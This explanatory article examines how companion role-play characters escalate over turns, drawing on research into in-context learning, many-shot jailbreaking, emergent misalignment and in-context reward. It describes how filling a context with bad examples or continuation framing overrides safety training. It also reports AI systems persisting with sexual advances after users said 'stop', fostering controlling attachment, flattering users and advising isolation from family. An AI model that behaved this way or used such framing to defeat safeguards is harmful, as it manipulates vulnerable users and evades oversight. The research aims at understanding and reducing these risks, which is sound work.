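# Feedback loops between user compliance and escalating model behavior in role-play

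## The loop between a user's replies and a model's conduct

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In role-play, the model writes a character's lines, and a person replies as themselves or as another character. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI let users keep talking with the same character, sometimes for months. In some of these conversations, the character becomes more sexual, violent, controlling or deluded than it was at the start, and the user carries on with the scene. Each of the model's lines shapes the user's reply, and that reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next line. The character's conduct can end up at a point that the user would not have accepted, and the model would not have produced, at the beginning. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, interviewed 16 users of role-play companions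 and concluded that a user's existing distress, the character's personality and the pattern of risky exchanges create a feedback loop that can escalate emotional and behavioral risks.

In an invented example, Nora, an adult, opens a companion app and picks Adrian, a character described as devoted, protective and a little jealous. She mentions that she is having dinner with a friend. Adrian asks who the friend is and adds that he will miss her. Nora finds this sweet and tells him so. He asks her to write when she arrives, and she does. An hour later he wants her home early, so she makes an excuse and leaves. Adrian thanks her and says this friend never seemed to care much about her anyway. Nora apologizes for having gone. By the end of the week he expects her to ask him before she makes plans, and she does. If he had demanded that in his first message, Nora would have closed the app, but the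 model probably would not have made that demand so early.

Adrian is an ordinary character for this market. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI, found that 18% of 1,468 popular character descriptions included an unhealthy attachment, such as possessiveness bordering on obsession.

### What happens at each turn

When Nora presses send, the app assembles one long text and passes it to the model. The text begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the character. Deng and colleagues say this prompt typically contains background, traits and example dialogues. Next comes the transcript of what Nora and Adrian have said so far, followed by her new message. The whole text, which the model processes before each reply, is called the context window. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the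 text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The app shows Nora the reply and appends it to the transcript. When she sends her next message, the model processes everything again, including its own last reply.

In OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, each text generation request is "independent and stateless", and a developer who manages the conversation by hand has to pass the earlier messages in again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* has the same instruction for the Claude models, with a revealing addition: the earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude at all, because a developer can write them. A jealous line in the transcript is therefore simply text to continue, whoever wrote it. (Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores the conversation on its side for a few minutes. That changes who keeps the transcript between turns, but the conversation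 still feeds the next reply.)

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training set, do not change during the role-play. Adrian runs on the same weights on Friday as on Monday, unless the company has swapped the model in between. If it hasn't, any change in his conduct must come from the text in the context window or from chance, since the model usually picks each word with some randomness. When examples in the context window cause the change, researchers call it in-context learning. As a role-play gets longer, Adrian's past replies make up more of the text in the context window relative to his description. If the description is 200 words long and each reply is 100, then after a hundred replies the model reads 10,000 words of Adrian's past conduct along with the description.

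App memory carries some of this over from one session to the next. When an old transcript no longer fits in the context window, or the user opens a new chat, the app supplies a shorter record. Deng and colleagues gave each character on their research platform a long-term memory and a retrieval step, which searches stored text for relevant passages and adds them to the context. OpenAI says ChatGPT's newer memory feature continually updates a summary of relevant context and can draw on past chats to do so. Replika describes a layered memory in which the user can see some entries, while a deeper system draws on patterns from the whole conversation history. It says that when the companion remembers something correctly, affirming or upvoting the response "helps reinforce it".

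If a stored note said that Nora checks in before going out, the next session would be able to begin where the last one ended, without the small steps that led there. She may not be able to look those steps up. Replika's *Is the chat history infinite* explains that users can view only the past four months of chat, while the companion retains everything it has learned since the beginning.

### Compliance, escalation and consent

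User compliance means following the model's lead by continuing the scene, matching its tone, or doing what the character asks. Nora does all of these in one evening. Calling her replies compliant doesn't mean she is to blame for Adrian's. A company chose the model, approved or hosted the character, and built a product in which continuing is the normal thing to do.

Escalation is a rise over turns in how sexual, violent, controlling, delusional or otherwise harmful the conduct is, measured on a stated scale. If someone rated Adrian's lines for control from 1 to 10, the question about the friend might score 2 and the rule about making plans 8. A filter that only labels lines as controlling or not could show that controlling lines became more frequent, but not that they became harsher. Misconduct early in a conversation is not escalation in this sense, because a loop has not had time to form.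 *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) analyzed 800 Google Play reviews that complained of sexual harassment by Replika, and in 79 of them the conduct came early in the conversation, sometimes within the first few messages.

Unlike Nora, an adversarial user sets out to get forbidden content and deliberately pushes the model toward it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how, in February 2024, a Reddit user found a trick question that led Microsoft's Copilot to present itself as a superior being demanding worship. Other people copied it for the spectacle, and Microsoft called it an exploit and patched it within days. Safeguards against such users check for attempts to get around the rules, but Nora makes none, and her messages would not look like an attack.

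It also differs from the case in which a user objects and the model ignores the objection. In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), Namvarpour and colleagues found persistent misbehavior, including sexual advances that continued after the user had written "no" or "stop". Another 10.6% described failed safety measures, with advances continuing after users downvoted the replies or chose a sibling or friend setting. The reviews date from 2017 to 2023 and are all complaints, so they cannot show how common this was among users, but they do show that a model can persist without any encouragement. The business model seems to have contributed, since 93 reviews described romantic or sexual openings that led to an offer of a paid subscription.

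The distinction affects measurement. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a taxonomy of harmful companion behavior, identifies unwanted sexual advances by the user's explicit discomfort, refusal or request to stop. That test is reasonable when the user objects, but it would flag nothing in a transcript like Nora's. The taxonomy defines a separate category, coercive and controlling behavior, by the chatbot's conduct. Adrian's behavior would fit that category whether or not Nora protested.

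The same would be true of many characters in novels, however, and escalation in consensual fiction is not in itself harm. People seek out these stories. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that relationship drama with male characters was among the most popular tropes, with boyfriends and husbands who range from supportive to jealous to abusive. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found a power imbalance in 26% of popular descriptions and connects it to a familiar trope of romantic fiction. Rougher content also doesn't reliably indicate that a user is in distress. Deng and colleagues followed 102 companion users and found that the group with the lowest scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety had the highest share of flagged exchanges, 24.1%, against less than 12% in each of the more distressed groups.

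The transcript often doesn't show whether the dinner was real. If Nora made it up, she and the model have written a story about a jealous lover, and the rising tension is the point of it. If she actually left her friend at the table, a commercial product has led her to give up an evening with someone who knows her. The transcript could be identical in both cases. Coding schemes don't always separate fiction from real events either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts both role-play between user and assistant and explicit courtship outside any story as romantic interest by the chatbot.

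A person can also cross from one situation to another without deciding to. Deng and colleagues distinguish deliberate boundary testing from unwanted boundary crossing, in which the character becomes sexual or suggestive when the user did not seek that. One participant, who only wanted to vent, had picked a harsh character. It responded antagonistically, and the messages grew more toxic. The participant reported that the exchange "fueled" the anger and that the character stayed "in my head" afterward.

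### The links of the loop

Adrian's demands grow partly because the model continues the pattern of its own past turns. Understanding AI explains this through next-word prediction, using sycophancy as its example. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, and each sycophantic response in the context makes further ones more likely. By the same reasoning, a jealous line makes another more likely, and the influence of such examples can grow as they fill the context window (the many-shot effect).

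Nora's reply also serves as a cue for the model. Calling the jealousy sweet signals that it is acceptable in the scene. It is less clear whether approval also works like a reward.

Post-training, the training after next-word prediction that makes a model a helpful and safe assistant, also gives it a default character, the Assistant persona. In a long conversation, the model's behavior or internal state can move away from that character, which is called persona drift. Nora changes too, since asking permission to go out is a smaller step once she has left one dinner early than it would have been on the first evening. The model's training, which ended before she opened the app, determines how strongly it responds to all of this, so two models given the same transcript may continue it differently.

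An episode from July 2025 shows how such links might work together when a crowd takes Nora's place. The @grok bot on the social network X, which runs on xAI's Grok model, posted antisemitic comments that grew worse over 16 hours. Its most extreme posts drew the most attention, and the bot had access to a live feed of what users were writing. After it picked an offensive nickname for itself and that post spread, it began using the name in other conversations. Understanding AI considers it plausible that the feed pushed the bot further. It also notes that the Grok chatbot on xAI's own website did not change in the same way, perhaps because it lacked such a feed. But xAI blamed an update that added new instructions to the @grok bot's context, and those instructions could account for some or all of the difference.

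### Loop gain

A loop like this keeps escalating if its gain is above 1 and levels off if its gain is below 1. Loop gain is how much a one-point rise in the model's intensity raises the intensity of its next turn, through the user's reply. If Adrian's conduct rises by one point and Nora's reply then raises his next line by 0.8 points, the gain is 0.8 and the loop levels off.

A small calculation makes the difference visible. Let m(t) be the model's intensity at turn t, let g be the loop gain, and let

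m(t+1) = g·m(t) + 1, starting at m(1) = 1.

The added 1 stands for a steady push from outside the loop, such as a character description that calls for jealousy.

| Turn | g = 0.8 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 15.94 |
| 20 | 4.94 | 57.27 |

With g = 0.8, the intensity settles at 5, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. With g = 1.1, it keeps growing. The two conversations are hard to tell apart at the second turn, which is one reason a short test could miss a loop that matters in a long role-play. A gain below 1 does not guarantee mild conduct, because the intensity settles at 1/(1 − g), which is 2 for a gain of 0.5 and 10 for a gain of 0.9.

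The gain is the product of how much the user's reply escalates in response to the model's line and how much the model's next line escalates in response to that reply. If Nora fully matches each escalation but the model escalates only 0.8 times as much as she does, the gain is 0.8. A developer can therefore bring the gain below 1 by changing only the model.

This equation is only an illustration, and its values of g are not fitted to data. A real rating scale has a maximum, and the gain would vary between people and over the course of a conversation. The equation also ignores everything before the latest turn. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a formal treatment of feedback between users and models, similarly assumes for its main results that each prompt depends only on the last response and each response only on the last prompt. Its general framework lets both depend on the whole conversation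 so far, which is closer to how a chat works.

Feedback measured in ordinary conversation is much weaker than in the growing column. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk with several models, then scored individual turns from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and for relationship-seeking, meaning attempts to act as a social peer and build a bond. For two fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model, it estimated how each side's score predicted the other's next score. A one-point rise in the model's sycophancy went with a rise of 0.06 in the user's, and a one-point rise in the user's went with a rise of 0.15 in the model's. For relationship-seeking, the figures were 0.07 and 0.14. Multiplying each pair gives a loop gain of about 0.01. The model's own previous score predicted its next one much more strongly (0.39 for sycophancy, 0.46 for relationship-seeking),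 but adding this effect to the loop gain still gives a total under 0.5.

These were everyday chats of about five turns, without a persistent character, and 90% of the human users got the lowest possible sycophancy score, so the model had little user sycophancy to respond to. The figure may be quite different for a user who has chosen a possessive lover as the character and answers in kind. When Kirk and colleagues replaced the people with a language model simulating a user, the user-to-model figures turned negative, at −0.08 for both traits, meaning that the more the simulated user flattered or sought a bond, the more the model pulled back.

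## How a model's earlier turns shape its next one

In the everyday chats that Kirk and colleagues scored, a model's behavior on one turn predicted its behavior on the next far better than the user's reply did. This doesn't show that the earlier turn caused the later one, since a model may simply behave similarly throughout a conversation with the same person. To find out, researchers have to change the earlier turns and see whether the next one changes.

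In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, using real conversations from two public collections. Four models answered the same user messages, first with the full transcript in the context window and then with parts of it removed or shortened. In one conversation about data analysis, the user asked for code using one method and later switched to another. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the first method and produced faulty code. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, and they saw errors, invented facts and habits of style spread from turn to turn in the same way. Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often preserved or improved the quality of the answers. It also made the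 median answer about 25% shorter, partly because the models repeated themselves less.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states, as an inequality, that a model is on average less likely to answer correctly when it reads its own earlier replies along with the user's messages than when it reads the user's messages alone. An early misreading of the task stays in the context window and keeps influencing later answers, even after the user has supplied enough information to correct it.

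Unlike code, role-play mostly doesn't have right answers. If Adrian was jealous on Monday, a user who likes the story will expect some jealousy on Tuesday. The model's tendency to match its earlier replies, which spoils the code, also keeps a character consistent.

### Earlier lines as evidence about who is speaking

A language model trains on text by many different speakers, and it can predict the next line of a dialogue more easily if it has a good guess about who is talking. A reader who opens a novel in the middle and finds a man asking his girlfriend who she is having dinner with can't tell whether he is curious or controlling. If he asks the same kind of question on each of the next nine pages, the reader will have little doubt that he is controlling. On one account of in-context learning, a model likewise infers which character is speaking from its own earlier lines, and that inference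 determines which next line is likely.

Bayes' rule describes how each line of dialogue changes the odds that a character is controlling. Suppose the odds before any dialogue, called the prior odds, are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and a controlling character is three times as likely as a gentle one to ask about the friend. That question raises the odds to 3 to 99, and a second line of the same kind raises them to 9 to 99, or about 8%. Since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, the log odds after the dialogue equal the log prior odds plus the evidence from each line.

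Researchers who take this view often speak of a model's "belief" in a persona. They mean a probability that they infer from the model's outputs, whether or not a model can believe anything.

### The many-shot power law

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reported the first careful measurements of how evidence from earlier turns adds up. The researchers filled the context windows of models such as Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 with invented exchanges in which the assistant behaved badly, then measured how likely the model was to behave badly when answering one more question. On Claude 2.0, five exchanges had no effect, but 256 consistently produced bad behavior. In one test, the assistant insulted users who asked harmless questions, which resembles something a companion app could produce.

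The results followed a power law:

−log P(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

P(n) is the probability of the bad answer after n examples, and the law describes the average of its logarithm over many questions. The left side is large when the answer is improbable and falls toward zero as the answer becomes certain. C sets the curve's starting height, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor. Anil and colleagues found similar curves on harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions. The models therefore seem to have picked up misconduct the same way they pick up any other pattern in their context, which makes it hard to stop them from doing so without damaging their ability to learn from context in general.

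A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain it. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used Bayes' rule to derive an alternative in which each example multiplies the odds of the matching behavior by the same factor. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) kept Bayes' rule but gave later examples less weight, consistent with the power law.

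### Deriving the curve

If every line that fits the persona added the same amount to the log odds, N lines would add an amount proportional to N. Bigelow and colleagues assume instead that the evidence shrinks along the way, so that in effect the nth line adds A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The sum of these amounts from the first line to the Nth is approximately

A·N^(1−α) / (1−α).

Writing γ for A/(1−α) gives

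log odds of the persona after N lines = log prior odds + γ·N^(1−α).

(With α set to 0, the evidence grows in proportion to N, as in the law of Arora and colleagues.) A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then turns the log odds into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

It gives 50% when the log odds are zero, close to 0% when they are far below zero, and close to 100% when they are far above.

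This numerical example of the curve uses γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and a prior of 1%. These parameters are invented and describe no real model. The log prior odds are ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.6. Since α = 0.5, N^(1−α) is the square root of N, so 20 lines add 0.5 × √20 = 2.24. That brings the log odds to −2.36, a probability of about 9%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a character that is ten times less likely at the start.

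| Lines that fit the persona | Probability, prior of 1% | Probability, prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 26% | 3% |
| 85 | 50% | 9% |
| 150 | 82% | 31% |
| 190 | 91% | 50% |
| 300 | 98% | 85% |

The probability starts low, climbs through the middle and levels off, even though each line adds a little less evidence than the one before. The midpoint comes where the evidence exactly cancels the log prior odds:

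N* = (−log prior odds / γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With a prior of 1%, the distance is (4.6/0.5)², or about 85 lines. With a prior of 0.1%, it is about 190 lines, so cutting the starting probability tenfold only slightly more than doubles the distance.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their equation on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with five persona datasets: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each dataset contains 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. The researchers placed up to 128 of these questions in the context window, each answered as the persona would answer it, and measured the probability that the model's answer to the next question would also match the persona. The matching answer was yes for half of the questions and no for the rest, so a general habit of agreeing would not have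 produced the result.

They also varied activation steering, a technique that adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity to make a persona more or less likely. In the full equation, steering adds a term to the log odds, as if it had changed the prior. The researchers fitted the equation to data from some steering strengths and predicted the model's behavior at others. Across the five datasets, these predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The predicted midpoints correlated with the measured ones at r = 0.97.

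These figures describe averages over many contexts. Bigelow and colleagues note that the equation fits such averages better than it fits the raw data, so it cannot predict the line at which a model's behavior will change in a particular conversation. The evidence for the Bayesian interpretation is also weaker than the evidence for the shape of the curve. When Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on seven instruction-tuned models, the average errors all lay between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Their Bayesian formula did best at extrapolating from the first 5% of a curve, but only in small models they had trained on artificial data. They conclude that the behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning but say they have not proved that language models learn that way.

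The number of examples needed also varies widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family as the main test model, began to match the personas after a few examples. A model like that could get past the slow start shown in the table within one evening's conversation.

### What post-training does to the curve

Post-training could make a harmful character harder to reach by lowering its prior, which starts the curve lower, or by lowering γ, which reduces the effect of each line. In the worked example, cutting the prior from 1% to 0.1% moves the midpoint from 85 lines to 190, while halving γ instead moves it to about 340. If γ were zero, adding lines would not make the character any more likely to appear.

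Early evidence suggested that post-training mostly made unsafe behavior less likely at the start, which is less effective than making it harder to learn from the context. Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples their fitted probability still rose until it leveled off near its maximum. The researchers concluded that tuning had not made the behaviors harder to learn from the context.

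Anil and colleagues had found much the same with the power law. Supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) both raised the curve's starting point, making a bad answer less likely without examples. Neither reduced the exponent, the rate at which further examples made a bad answer more likely. The researchers then trained models specifically to answer well after up to ten bad examples. Bad answers became rarer when there were few examples, but they still grew more likely at about the same rate as examples were added.

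Post-training can change more than the prior, as Arora and colleagues found in experiments with artificial data. They took small models that had learned five kinds of symbol sequence and trained them to favor one. With enough supervised training, the prior shifted abruptly, and larger models needed more training before it did. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, also changed how well the models predicted each kind of sequence, and made them worse at predicting the favored one. Some models released since 2024 hardly respond to bad examples at all.

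### Text to continue and text to consult

The equation counts lines that fit a persona, whether they come from Adrian's past replies, his description or Nora's messages. But whether a harmful passage leads the model to write more like it depends heavily on how the passage is presented.

The experiments showing that a model's earlier turns shape its next one grew out of research on emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior on one narrow topic spreads to unrelated ones. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues first observed emergent misalignment in 2025, in models further trained on a narrow kind of misconduct. Afonin and colleagues then reported that narrow examples in the context window could produce it without further training. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions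 to prioritize the context made it worse.

Liu and colleagues suspected that these demonstrations combined two influences, the harmful text itself and a format that invited the model to carry on in the same role. To separate them, they showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports, presenting each set in two ways. In the demonstration version, the answers appeared as replies to users' questions, with a blank space for the next reply. In the document version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and a second model judged whether each answer was both coherent and seriously misaligned.

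After the demonstrations, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned in the finance version and 32.3% in the sports version. After the documents, only 0.6% and 0.8% were, an average gap of 30 to 32 percentage points. Demonstrations led to more misaligned answers than documents in all ten sets of examples for each topic, though the gap in a single set ranged from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports. The average gap was still 27 to 30 points when the researchers kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime. Human raters who did not know which version an answer came from found a similar gap.

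One of the unrelated questions came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. When the reckless advice was presented as demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. The model called the isolation normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language when the same advice was presented as documents. None of the financial examples had mentioned isolation from friends, which is one of the things Adrian pushes Nora toward.

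In a further test, Liu and colleagues presented one set of reckless financial answers in different formats:

| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned answers to the 64 questions |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Demonstrations with a space for the next reply | 37.5% |
| Log of an assistant's replies, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
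| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had no effect by itself, and a record of an assistant's past misconduct had little. Most of the effect came from continuation framing, which presents earlier text as behavior for the model to continue. The content also mattered, since none of the model's answers were misaligned when Liu and colleagues kept the instruction but replaced the harmful example answers with sensible ones of the same length. They acknowledge that generic obedience could explain much of this, because a model that follows an instruction to imitate bad behavior will behave badly.

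Another experiment presented harmful answers either as the assistant's own earlier turns in a real chat format or as the output of a software tool, and the effect of the source differed between models. Without an instruction to continue, at most 4.8% of later answers were misaligned in any version. With the instruction, Gemini's rate rose to between 45% and 52% for both sources. Grok 4.1's rate reached 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports when the earlier turns were its own, but stayed below 2% when the same text came from a tool.

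Three other leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, gave no misaligned answers in either the demonstration or the document version. Liu and colleagues tested these three only in a small screening, with 32 answers per condition, so their true rates could still be several percent. Even that would be far below Gemini's 40.6% in the same screening.

More examples did not always strengthen the effect either. In Gemini, the effect of the finance demonstrations peaked at about 40% with two to eight examples, then fell to 7.8% with 64 as refusals became more common. In the many-shot experiments, by contrast, the effect rose steadily with the number of examples. The Gemini result comes from a single series of examples, so the content of the later ones might explain the drop. But a long run of blatantly bad advice could also plausibly make the pattern easier for the model to detect and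 refuse.

### Harmless turns among harmful ones

A role-play usually mixes different kinds of lines. Adrian asks about Nora's day, jokes, comforts her and then demands to know where she is. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, studied a simpler mixture. They filled the context with exchanges in which the assistant had helped with some harmless and some harmful requests, then tested four open models on 1,404 new harmful requests.

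Harmless and harmful examples had different effects in all four models, so the models had not learned only that the assistant goes along with whatever people ask. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones made the model less likely to help with the next harmful request, perhaps because the harmless examples strengthened the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. In OLMo-3.1-32B, they made no significant difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, they slightly increased harmful compliance, though that model resisted the examples well throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that its developer trained it against long runs of harmful examples but not against mixed ones.

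The training stage also seems to matter. Dai and Patel could test OLMo at several points in its training because its developers publish intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, but this effect was gone after direct preference optimization. A companion built on a model with only supervised fine-tuning might therefore become easier to lead into harm through friendly, harmless cooperation, although Dai and Patel tested requests for harmful help, not romance.

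The order of the examples had a large effect in the three models that responded to them. Harmful examples were most effective when they came last, just before the new request. Placing them last rather than first made a difference of 35 percentage points in Gemma, against about 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Bigelow and colleagues' equation does not account for this, because it counts lines without regard to their position.

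Dai and Patel also checked whether models copied a fixed opening phrase from the examples. Llama used the phrase "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals, so it kept the style of the earlier replies while declining to do what they did. Gemma almost never copied a phrase when it refused. A model that behaves like Llama might be able to keep Adrian's voice and pet names while turning down one of his demands, so the user would not lose the character when the model set a limit.

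### How far the results carry over to role-play

A role-play app has its model continue in the same manner. Like the demonstrations, the transcript ends where the next reply belongs. Liu and colleagues also found that a character description alone could be enough to produce misaligned answers. When they gave Gemini an explicitly misaligned persona and no examples, 68.8% of its answers were misaligned in the finance version and 42.2% in the sports version. A character like Adrian, who is devoted and a little jealous, is much milder, and his description might restrain escalation as well as encourage it.

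Emergent misalignment is surprising because it transfers between unrelated subjects, such as from bad financial advice to a question about moving abroad. A jealous character like Adrian can become more jealous without that transfer, because his next demand is similar to his last one. When Liu and colleagues tested documents retrieved by a search step, an instruction to follow the documents' pattern raised unsafe answers on the same topic from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports. On the broad set of questions, the finance documents raised misalignment only from 0% to 4.5%.

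The comparison is weaker because real dialogue is varied, while the many-shot curve comes from uniform questions and answers that all show the same behavior. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues subtracts lines that don't fit the persona from those that do. If a share f of the lines fits, γ shrinks to γ(2f − 1). With three controlling lines for every gentle one, γ is halved, and the midpoint in the worked example moves from 85 lines to about 340. With equal numbers, the evidence cancels out. Their experiments used only lines that fit, so this part of the formula is untested. It also treats tenderness as evidence against a controlling character, though many controlling characters in fiction are often tender. If the model has learned that type from novels, a sweet message after a threat could make the controlling persona more likely.

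Recency would tend to strengthen the loop once a scene has begun to escalate, because the harshest lines are then the most recent. The context window's limit could add to this. An app that drops the oldest messages first removes the polite start of the relationship, and unless its summary preserves that start, Adrian has always been harsh in the transcript the model receives.

In the experiments, researchers chose the earlier turns, whereas in a role-play the model generates them itself. Suppose the controlling character has a prior probability of 10% and makes a jealous remark in 80% of his lines, while the gentle character does so in 20%. The chance that the next line is jealous is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. A jealous line raises the probability of the controlling character to 31%, and any other line lowers it to about 3%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often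 each outcome happens, is still 10%.

A model that followed Bayes' rule exactly and read only its own lines would therefore settle into the controlling character in some conversations and the gentle one in others, with no overall drift toward either. Chance remarks early on would largely determine which. Conversations would escalate on average only if something else caused it, and the model giving its own lines too much weight could be enough. If it counted each line as twice the evidence it is, the average in this example would rise from 10% to 17% after a single turn. Huang and colleagues found models relying too heavily on their own past replies, although in ordinary tasks. The shrinking evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' equation would have the opposite effect, and which effect is stronger in a long role-play is an open question.

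Imitation alone also has a limit. Suppose the gentle character typically scores 2 out of 10 for control and the controlling one 6. As the probability of the controlling character rises from 1% to 82%, the expected score of the next line rises from about 2 to 5.3, but it never passes 6, however long the conversation lasts. For Adrian to reach 8, the model would have to switch to a harsher type of character or continue the upward trend, as many stories do. The experiments on examples in context did not test whether models continue such a trend, because none arranged the examples in order of increasing severity.

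The user's replies can also influence the model's next turn, because they are part of the same transcript. When Nora tells Adrian that his question is sweet, her reply fits a story about a possessive man and a partner who enjoys his attention. It is evidence about Adrian's character, but unlike his own lines, it comes from outside the model.

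## Whether a user's approval works as a reward

When Nora calls Adrian's question sweet, her reply might act as a reward. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common by changing a model's weights. The weights stay fixed during a chat, although a company may use people's ratings to train a later version. In-context reinforcement is the hypothesis that approval in the context window makes the approved behavior more common without any training.

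A researcher could test whether approval works as a reward with three versions of one transcript. The model, playing Adrian, asks the same jealous question in each, but the user, Nora, praises it in one, changes the subject in another and objects in the third. If approval works as a reward, another jealous line should be most likely after the praise. Another possibility is that the model imitates the question because it is in the transcript, and Nora's reply only indicates what she wants next. The question should then make more jealous lines likely even when she changes the subject or objects.

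The total change in the model's behavior is then a sum of two parts:

log P(repeat, given the line and the reply) − log P(repeat, given neither) = presence effect + reply effect

The presence effect is the change the jealous line causes when the user replies neutrally. The reply effect is the further change when the user instead praises the line or objects to it.

Imitation alone keeps a model within a character's usual range, but a model that pursued approval could go beyond it. If Nora seemed to like each remark better than the milder one before, the model would probably try a still stronger one next.

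### Scores attached to past attempts

The main evidence for in-context reinforcement comes from puzzles and writing tasks. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt the same task repeatedly. Before each attempt, the context window contained the model's earlier attempts, each with a number labeled as its reward. It usually also contained an instruction to try something different or to build on the attempts with the highest rewards.

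One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Within 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 puzzles this way, compared with 49% when it made separate attempts without seeing the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 produced the rewards itself by rating how promising each step looked. In a creative writing task, an automated judge preferred the texts written with rewards to the best of 50 separate attempts in about 94% of comparisons. Performance dropped without the rewards or when the context held only the last three attempts.

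Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, an open model. Attention heads are the components that draw on earlier text. In 29% of them, attention to a past response was significantly correlated with that response's reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The reward scores evidently affect how the model processes its past attempts. It is less clear that they cause the improvement, since a model could also do better because it has several earlier attempts to work from.

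### Flipping the rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, separated these explanations by changing the rewards but keeping the attempts the same. They used two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. In one version, the model saw the true rewards. In others, the researchers left the rewards out, replaced them with random values, or flipped them so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best.

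With Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, all four versions beat attempts made without any history by similar margins. The model did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones on the programming problems, but it still improved.

The researchers then gave six models the same five past attempts in every version, changing only the rewards. Of the 360 task-model pairs, 213 did no better with the past attempts than without them. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with random or flipped rewards as with true ones. Only 14 did best with true rewards, which is 3.9% of all pairs and about 10% of the 147 that improved.

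A further experiment came closer to the question about Adrian, because it measured repetition instead of success. Kwon and colleagues showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten past programs for a problem and counted how often it wrote one of them again. Without seeing them, it happened to produce a matching program 16.3% of the time. When it saw them without rewards, the figure rose to 34.3%. They also followed the attempts with the lowest and highest rewards individually:

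| What the model saw | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Past attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Past attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| The same, with every reward set to zero | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| True rewards, with an instruction not to repeat | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

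The rewards affected repetition in the direction that reinforcement predicts, but weakly. Showing the worst attempt raised the log probability of writing it again by an average of 0.416 per token. Adding a reward changed that by at most 0.058, or about 14% of the increase, compared with showing the attempt without one. Praise and objection are opposites, so a closer parallel is the difference between marking the worst attempt truthfully and marking it as the best, which was 0.114, or 27%.

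Showing the model the best attempt raised the repetition rate by 0.7 points, and adding the attempt's high reward raised it by another 1.2. Measured by log probability, however, the reward added almost nothing (0.173 against 0.162), so the two measures conflict on whether praise for a good attempt matters much. The evidence is more consistent for bad attempts, which the model kept repeating despite their low scores.

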